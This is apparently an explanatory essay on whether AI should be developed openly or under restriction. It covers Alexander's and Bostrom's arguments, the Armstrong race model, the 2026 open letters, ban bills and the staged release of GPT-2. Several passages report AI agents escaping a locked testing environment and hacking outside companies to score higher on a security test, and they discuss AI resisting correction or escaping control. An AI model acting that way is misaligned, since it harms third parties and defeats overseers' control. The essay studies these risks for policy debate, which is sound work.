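The argument depends more on Altman's phrase about collective force. Societies limit crime with police, courts and locks, and through the honesty of most people. Good users of AI might have a similar advantage if one of them could find a software flaw and issue a repair that protects everybody. But that depends on how attack and defence compare in each field, which researchers have to measure. Altman was also comparing many AIs with one overwhelmingly powerful AI, so his answer does not establish whether open release is safer than several closed developers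 under public supervision.

Hibbard had given a similar answer in 2008 but relied more on institutions. He wanted competent, well-meaning people to build AI before malicious people did, and then use it to stop them. He expected democratic governments to lead this effort because they controlled more technological resources than anyone else, and he wanted a broad public movement to keep the governments' intentions good. However, companies have developed the leading models.

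Alexander worried most about careless developers, whom good intentions would not stop. If the basic design of a superhuman AI were public, anyone could run it before others had finished testing it, so "the most careless person in the world" would set the pace. This objection is strongest if AI jumps suddenly from modest to superhuman ability. Hibbard expected gradual progress, with time for the public to get used to weaker systems such as voice interfaces and household robots. The public has had several years with chatbots, which fits his forecast so far, but progress could still speed up.

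Goertzel and Pitt conceded more than Altman did. They accepted that terrorists might turn an open project into "something terribly dangerous and destructive". They thought nobody could weigh this risk rigorously against the benefits, and preferred openness on intuition. One reason was that terrorists made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available to them, because people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into a working device. That is less reassuring if the published item is a general-purpose model, which might supply some of the missing skill. Their point about secrecy remains more convincing. They argued that an elite group may lose control of its AI because its leaders become corrupt, outsiders use force, or a member defects.

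In *Transparent AGI*, a blog post replying to the petition's critics, Goertzel (2016) grants that any particular system might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group. But he argues that the critics treat the system as fixed, when openness would also affect what people build. If a varied group of contributors makes a sturdier and more benevolent AI, secrecy lowers the risk from malicious users but raises the risk from a company whose commercial aims keep it from seeing faults. He says he has no "knockout argument" for openness and that his opponents have none for secrecy.

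In his view, much depends on how AGI arrives. If it needs one simple trick, a trustworthy group might reasonably keep the trick secret. If it needs many components built up over years, a large community can help, and the secrets will get out anyway because companies' employees change jobs. The ACLU of Oklahoma, a civil liberties group, also cites frequent job changes in Silicon Valley as a reason AI breakthroughs are hard to keep secret. Employees do spread ideas this way, but they can't memorise a model's weights. Today's leading models also differ from Linux, which grew out of thousands of small contributions. Each model depends on an expensive training run that one organisation controls, so publishing the result brings in outside help only after most of the work is done.

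Some critics also predicted that large companies would buy any small group that made progress. Goertzel answered that OpenAI's founders were too rich to be bought and that his own colleagues were too idealistic. OpenAI's later turn towards closed models shows that a group can change course without selling itself to a rival.

### The open letter of July 2026

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter published on 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other groups asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI had unveiled its open-weight Kimi K3 a week earlier and that politicians in Washington had talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, and its signatories present open weights as a way for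 the United States to stay ahead.

Supporters of open development argue first that it widens access. A start-up, university or public body can build on a published model without training its own, which few could afford. It can also use small, specialised models for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one. The 2016 petition made a similar argument for poorer countries, where companies tend to wait until they see a profit. Local developers can adapt an open system to local needs straight away.

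The letter also claims that open weights increase competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Many firms can host the same published model, so a customer who dislikes one firm's price can move to another without changing models. But Shepard notes that developers of closed models recover the cost of training by selling access, so a company that gives its model away needs income from something else.

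The signatories also emphasise that an organisation with its own copy of a model gains control over its data and whatever it builds on the model. These benefits are the part of the letter that is hardest to dispute, because they do not depend on whether outsiders can understand the weights or whether good users can stop bad ones.

On safety, the signatories point out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that relying on a few such models means one failure could affect everyone, whereas a broad community can test and strengthen open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise holds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. However, open models can also lead to shared failures. If thousands of companies build products on one popular open-weight model, they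 may all inherit the same flaw, and nobody can repair every copy at once.

The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models, but it does not by itself require publishing the weights, since a developer could give hospitals and security firms early access to a closed model. Anthropic, which did not sign, says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models but disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*.

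The letter asks policymakers to:

- help start-ups and researchers get computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- avoid "premature restrictions" that reduce competition or push innovation abroad
- support applications that spread the use of AI across the economy
- leave distillation legal and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It was a sensitive subject that week because the US government had just accused Moonshot of stealing from American companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

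The signatories do not say when a restriction would stop being premature. They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can withdraw, but it suits released weights poorly, because people will already have copies by the time someone has demonstrated the harm.

### Who signed, and what they gain

According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft shepherded the letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed on the first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that these leading closed-model companies would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI signed by the next day and Google over the same weekend. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*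 (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

| Signatory | When it signed | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Sells the chips that companies need to run their own models |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Rents out computers for open models, but also sells access to closed ones |
| Hugging Face | 24 July | Runs a website where people download open-weight models |
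| CrowdStrike | 24 July | Sells cyber defence, for which the letter says strong models are necessary |
| Mozilla and the Linux Foundation | 24 July | Non-profits with a long commitment to open source software |
| OpenAI and Google | By 26 July | Sell mostly closed models, which compete with open ones |
| Amazon | By 2 August | Rents out the computers on which customers run models |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That seems wrong, since Microsoft sells closed models through its Azure cloud service, as the news site The State of AI points out. The site calls the signatories a "coalition of interests". Nvidia's interest is especially clear, because thousands of companies running their own models would probably buy more chips than a few large providers.

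The signatures of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain by commercial interest, but the letter doesn't oblige signatories to release any models. A company can support other people's right to publish weights while keeping its own best models private. The signatories' commercial interests are a reason to check the letter's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Hibbard reached some of the same conclusions in 2008, when there was no market in open-weight models.

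### People who cannot trust a company with their data

Privacy matters most to people whose governments might punish them for what they type. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He imagines a dissident using AI to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests. Her government might demand them from the company, or a spy or dishonest employee might steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her requests never leave it.

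Gladstein also argues that open models are accessible to more people. Closed services usually require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian governments, while anyone with an internet connection can download an open model. He says the foundation has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants over the past year. Activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet.

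His argument is strong for people in the dissident's position, and it does not depend on anyone finding errors by inspecting weights. But he admits that running models locally is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. An activist who rents a server to run a larger model has to trust the company that owns it. Even a local model does not protect her if the police seize her unlocked laptop.

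Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open weights, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI and Google having signed the July letter. He is more persuasive about governments. He argues that authoritarian states, particularly China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists who go without it fall further behind. Those states can also download open-weight models, and they have far more computers to run them on. But China has companies that can build strong models for its government, while dissidents have no such alternative. A ban on publishing weights would therefore probably hurt dissidents more than the governments watching them.

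## The case for restricting development

Supporters of restriction worry more about future systems that nobody, including their developers, can control than about who can use today's models. Some would let careful organisations build powerful AI as long as they kept the designs and weights private. Others would stop everyone from training it, because an AI that its developer cannot control is dangerous even on a guarded computer.

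### Alexander's argument against publishing

Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* in December 2015, just after OpenAI announced that it would share its work. He begins with an invented history in which the elites of the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T, and they send instructions to every household. But a bomb assembled incorrectly destroys half the planet, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

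Levy had asked OpenAI's founders about "Dr. Evil", who would use AI for bad ends. Alexander thinks humanity would be lucky if anyone at all could control the first superhuman AI, so he imagines a race between two other people. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test hers for as long as that takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

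1. A careless developer is faster than a careful one, because testing takes time.
2. If the careful developer publishes her work, the careless one can use it immediately.
3. AI may go from well below human ability to far above it so suddenly that nobody has time to correct mistakes.
4. Superhuman AI is very hard to control without long preparation.
5. Therefore, publishing the principles of powerful AI risks a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, and developers should not do it.

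Careless developers work fast and can use published research, but this shows only that they will have the technology early. That happens with many technologies and is usually bearable. It becomes fatal when progress is sudden and control is difficult. If progress is gradual, a careless developer's system will be only slightly stronger than everyone else's, and other people can contain the damage when it fails. If control is easy, even a hasty developer will build a system that its owner can control, and the main worry is what the owner wants, which is what worried OpenAI's founders. Alexander agrees that their plan makes most sense in a world of slow progress and easy control, but he doubts that we live in one.

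His evidence for sudden progress comes mainly from evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons, so a small improvement in brains may make an enormous practical difference. His example of the difficulty of control is Google Maps, which occasionally directs people off cliffs despite years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix its program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed. These analogies show that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe more specifically how sudden progress might happen. Researchers might find a way to run AI on far less hardware, AI might design ever faster hardware, or it might become good enough at programming to improve its own software quickly.

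The argument also assumes that Dr. Amoral owns a computer large enough to run what he downloads, and that secrecy would keep Dr. Good ahead. Alexander was not confident of the second assumption, because people in the field had told him that several careless teams were already moving fast. He wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate gamble to help a more careful team catch up.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made much the same argument to his colleagues (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as powerful AI came closer.

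### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander the following March. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it could not suddenly multiply its intelligence by finding more hardware or wasting less. An AI would also need time to gain knowledge, because that involves interacting with the world.

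Dr. Amoral would find it hard to hide because his computers would be enormous and his AI would have to deal with the outside world. A government could find the project and stop it, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Hibbard thought governments would do this only if the public overwhelmingly demanded transparency. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if she worked in secret.

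Hibbard was right that few institutions can afford the computing power, but this and his later argument about criminals support publishing designs and not finished weights. His point about knowledge also has exceptions in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers without contact with the physical world, so an AI can practise as fast as its hardware allows.

Hibbard's reply also helps the people he was arguing against. If only a few institutions can build the most powerful AI, and governments can see them doing it, a law limiting its development becomes much easier to enforce. Hibbard had shown that governments might be able to stop secret projects, and the same ability would let them stop public ones.

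### How a race makes careful teams careless

Competition can push any developer into carelessness, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed with a simple mathematical model. Alexander, writing later, treats carelessness as a trait that some developers have and others lack.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

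A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

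Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. What they do depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** Each thinks it has an even chance of winning. If a completely safe team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points. But it also takes on a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore stay completely safe, and A wins with no risk of disaster.
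- **Each team knows only its own capability.** At these settings, a team's best safety level is half its capability, because weaker teams have more reason to gamble. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B would rather win with very little safety than let A succeed. A can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, because B would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. A wins, with a 70% risk of disaster.

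At these settings, knowing a rival's capability is harmful on average, because the gap between two random teams is less than 1 three times out of four. But if B's capability were only 0.4, A would lead by more than 1 and could stay completely safe. The table gives the average risk of disaster across all possible capabilities, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
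|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams nearly halves the risk when they have information about capabilities. Halving the maximum capability makes the race more dangerous, because skill then matters less and skipping precautions matters more. Adding teams also raises the risk at this lower capability, though at higher capabilities it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research where cutting corners brings little advantage.

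Armstrong and colleagues do not include publication in their model, but in it, when all competitors know each other's strength, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. A leader that publishes its weights gives its rivals some of its capability and shrinks that lead. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay about the company's early years, similarly objects that sharing results creates more close competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. Publication could therefore raise or lower the risk, and what is published matters too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers openness about safety techniques separately from openness about source code.

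The model is useful mainly for showing that a race can be very dangerous even if every team would prefer to be safe. Its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes a single race with one winner and no second chance, so the first powerful AI settles everything. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can learn from failures. They also do not know the exact chance that a missing precaution will cause a disaster.

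### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

Since 2023, supporters of restriction have put forward several public demands, which differ a good deal in strictness.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that bound all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer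 scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Biologists had kept to their voluntary moratorium in 1974, but AI companies went on to train much stronger models.

The institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as varied as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security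 adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. More than 134,000 people have signed.

Supporters disagree about whether the demand is a ban. Russell says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while a signatory writing in Asia Times calls it an unequivocal global ban. In practice it would work as a ban for as long as scientists disagreed about safety, and the statement does not specify who decides when they have reached consensus.

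The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but Hardin reports only that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% may include people who have no view or who want rules short of a ban.

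**Pacing the Frontier**, published by employees of leading AI companies on 28 July 2026, makes a much milder request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. The employees are concerned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is not yet a way for all of them to slow down together.

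The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. Senior researchers were well represented among the signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces a count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

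Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording too soft because phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. He added that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate, so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is.

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled this bill on 23 September 2026. In their official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways. It is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It is also any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing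 the US government. The bill would:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying such systems
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models
- have that agency monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty"
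- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The summary's wording supports this objection, since "match or exceed" is a lower bar than the 2025 statement's "all humans", and today's strongest models arguably meet it for a broad range of tasks. The clause about easy modification would be a particular problem for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune them. A narrower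 definition with measurable thresholds would help, although legislators would have to specify which tests count.

### Benefits, rivals and power

Any pause delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Supporters of the 2025 statement answer that developers can still make controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. That is only a partial answer, because the range of work general-purpose models can do is what makes them useful in research. A better reply is that a year's pause delays new medicines by a year, which some patients will not survive, but human extinction would mean that nobody ever got them. Many people would think the pause worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by even one percentage point, but if it did not lower the chance at all, those patients would have died for no reason.

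The value of a pause therefore depends on what people can do with the time. One commentator quoted by thezvi thinks stopping for a year at GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have changed nothing. But AI agents have since made the best safety researchers so much faster that six extra months might now be decisive. This is a reason to prepare for a pause at the right moment, as the Pacing the Frontier signatories want, rather than pausing too early.

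Another objection is that a developer who stops alone only hands the lead to someone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, and Amodei as favouring a slowdown on similar terms.

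These conditional promises are worth little until someone can check that everyone is complying. Chinese developers are close enough behind that the United States could lose its lead if it paused for long without China's agreement. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to start with. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, answers the concern more directly by saying that an international race to the bottom may have no winner. If the winning country cannot control what it has built, coming first is no advantage. That reply is convincing for superintelligence but much less so for ordinary improvements, which could give the leading country real military and economic power.

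Critics of restriction also worry about whoever is still allowed to develop AI. Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate even without restrictions, because intelligence can be used to earn money, which buys more intelligence. He also warned that companies could capture their regulators, since AI is so complicated that officials would rely on the industry's expertise. Alexander answered that rule by Google would be bad but not on the same scale as extinction. This is true, but it justifies accepting concentrated power only if restriction makes extinction less likely.

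The objection that restrictions concentrate power applies to some proposals more than others. A rule against publishing weights leaves the strongest AI with the companies that already have it. A pause on training does the same if those companies can keep selling their existing models while newcomers cannot build competing ones. A ban on superintelligence that covers everyone gives no company exclusive rights to it, although the agency enforcing the ban would gain a great deal of power.

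### How the 2015 premises have aged

Experience since 2015 supports the premise that careless developers are faster. The Pacing the Frontier signatories, who include senior figures at the leading companies, describe intense competitive pressure. But developers sometimes pause. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. According to Axios, Altman said that the company paused its training as a result and that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

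How much publication helps careless developers now depends on what a developer publishes. Published designs help them less than Alexander supposed, because Dr. Amoral would still need a fortune in chips to train a leading model. Published weights help more, because they contain the result of that training. Even so, someone who downloads a model gets only that model, and would need very large resources to turn it into a superhuman one.

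The premise of sudden progress has fared worst so far. To illustrate a "hard takeoff", Alexander imagined an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by 1 February. Nothing so abrupt has happened in the almost eleven years since. Developers have released a long series of steadily better models, and people have had time to study each one, much as Hibbard predicted.

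AI progress has been gradual so far, but it may not stay gradual once AI does most AI research, which is when the Pacing the Frontier signatories expect trouble. Some arguments for restriction also don't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI because it does the work better, until they can no longer replace it even if it stops serving them.

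The premise that control is difficult has gained the most support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in a breach that the company took nearly two weeks to discover. These agents were far less capable than the superhuman AI that Alexander feared, and people were still able to stop them. But they belonged to a company that keeps its best models private, so a rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the escape. The escape is better evidence for limiting what anyone may train than for Alexander's narrower advice to keep research secret.

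## The case for testing first and releasing by degrees

Some people think a developer should decide separately about releasing its ideas, code, data, safety methods and weights, and should test a model before giving more people access to it. They don't want developers to publish everything or to stop training. In their view, whether open AI is safe depends on what a developer releases, to whom and when.

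### Bostrom's separate verdicts

Bostrom worked out most of the theory in 2016, soon after OpenAI's launch. He describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. The leading companies already published many papers and some code. A lab could go much further and put webcams in its meetings, or share its safety methods and keep everything else private.

In the near term, Bostrom thinks almost any extra openness is good, because code costs almost nothing to copy and publication puts existing techniques to use sooner. Over several years the effect is less clear, since a company that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them. Some incentives would remain, because the inventor has a head start while others copy the idea, and researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable.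 For example, a mining company gains from a new way to reach its own difficult ore even if every rival copies the method. His best guess is that a lab that chooses openness speeds up progress, while a law that forced openness on everyone might speed it up or slow it down.

He considers two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, making the race to build it closer, or bringing in more outsiders.

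He expects the effect on speed to be modest. That effect matters most to someone who prioritizes people alive today, because almost 1% of them die each year and would miss whatever advanced AI could do for them. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care much more about avoiding extinction than about getting the benefits early.

Bostrom worries most that openness would make the race closer. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more teams will be near the front. Suppose a method of controlling the AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A team with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but a team with a two-month lead will be overtaken by a less careful one. The same happens if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. In the mathematical model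 by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's caution also depends on the size of its lead. Bostrom adds that some precautions may be impossible to prepare in advance, so even a team that was careful from the start might have to stop at the end to work on them.

A closer race also makes it less likely that one small group takes all the benefits, which was why OpenAI's founders wanted a close race. Bostrom accepts this but thinks a world of many independent powers has its own dangers. If it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but remains expensive to defend against one, the chance that somebody releases one grows with the number of groups that can. He also doubts that many AIs would reliably keep each other in check, because developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw.

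The main long-run benefit he sees is outside scrutiny. Developers constantly learn how capable their system is but get much less feedback about how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias, and for some of this work they need to know the risks and plans, not the full code. He can therefore favour openness about safety and goals while fearing openness about code.

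| What a developer shares | Likely long-run effect | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | More teams near the front, with less time for caution | Cheap early on, dangerous near the end |
| Training data | Removes one of the few advantages left when algorithms are public | No separate verdict |
| Safety techniques and known risks | More people working on control, with less bias | Good, if it reveals little else |
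| Capabilities and forecasts | The public and governments can prepare, but competitors may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Widely attractive projects gain support, and rivals trust each other more | Good |

Whether a lab should publish its code depends on timing. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a lab publishes now will have spread anyway by the time the race is tight, so a lab could start open and stop publishing later. But Bostrom points out that a lab that can stop whenever it likes has not made a believable promise to share the benefits, and making that promise is one of the main reasons to be open.

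He calls his conclusions tentative, and they rest more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements. He also wrote before the dispute centred on weights. His objection to publishing code seems to apply more strongly to weights, since publishing them gives away the result of an expensive training run. But the objection applies mainly to releases near the frontier, because the leader's closest rivals don't need a model that is two years behind.

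### Krakovna's division of the code

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) describes a compromise between secrecy and publication, which she names after the mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. She divides information about AI into strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. She accepts Bostrom's view that sharing strategic information is probably good, and asks which technical information is safe to share.

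She would share papers and data more freely than code, because researchers need them more and it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. She would not publish all the code needed to run an AGI, since anyone with enough computing power could then start one and might be unable to stop it. But she would publish some of it. An AI's objective function scores how well it is doing, and a separate part of the program, the optimiser, works out how to raise the score. If a developer published only the objective function, people could check what the AI was aiming for without learning how to build it.

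That division suits the AI Krakovna had in mind better than current language models. Much of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next piece of text, which reveals very little about how it will treat a user. Later training often relies on scores from other models, whose weights are just as hard to interpret. A closer equivalent today is a plain-language document in which a company describes how it wants its model to behave, but readers cannot confirm from the document that the training worked.

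Krakovna also wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to share. She admitted that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company followed them, but saw little harm in writing them down.

### How staged release and structured access work

Staged release turns this position into a procedure:

1. Before release, the developer and outside testers measure how much the model could help a criminal and how easily they can get around its safeguards.
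2. The developer gives everyone a smaller version, or gives a few people the full one.
3. For a set period it looks for misuse, while researchers study the model and potential victims prepare.
4. It compares the findings with criteria it chose beforehand, then widens access, waits or stops.

Without the criteria, a company under commercial pressure can treat almost any result as permission to continue. A developer can reverse every stage of release until it publishes the weights, so it makes sense to test before then.

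Structured access lets chosen users do specified things with a model without receiving its weights. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed it in 2022 as a general alternative to publishing models. A bank's security team that proves its identity might get the model's help finding flaws in the bank's software, while the same request from an ordinary account would be refused. A university might be allowed to fine-tune a model or study its internals on the developer's computers. Structured access can continue indefinitely, whereas staged release normally ends with everyone having access.

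Anthropic used structured access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that it announced in April 2026. It gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

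The weakness of structured access is that somebody has to choose the users and can choose badly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when American frontier models declined to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Registration also excludes people who cannot safely identify themselves, such as Gladstein's dissident.

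### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper and the smallest version, with 124 million weights, but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

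OpenAI used the time to let several research groups study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text, and the full model's text averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

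That result fits several explanations. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, as critics said when they accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay may have discouraged misuse, or the misuse may have escaped notice, since spammers have no reason to disclose which program they used. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once. Still, the episode shows that a company can use a delay to collect evidence it would not otherwise have had.

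The delay also did not stop others from releasing a similar model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size, which they had trained by following the published work, using about $50,000 of computing. This counts against Krakovna's confidence that papers are hard to turn into working systems. Two graduates could not afford to reproduce a leading model today, but a competing company can, and a developer's delay protects people only until someone else releases something similar.

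After GPT-2, OpenAI mostly stopped working towards publishing its models. It offered GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, with a waiting list until November 2021, and never released the weights. The company said that selling access would help pay for research, that few customers could run a model that large themselves, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. This is the reversal that Bostrom had described, but because OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons, it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to caution.

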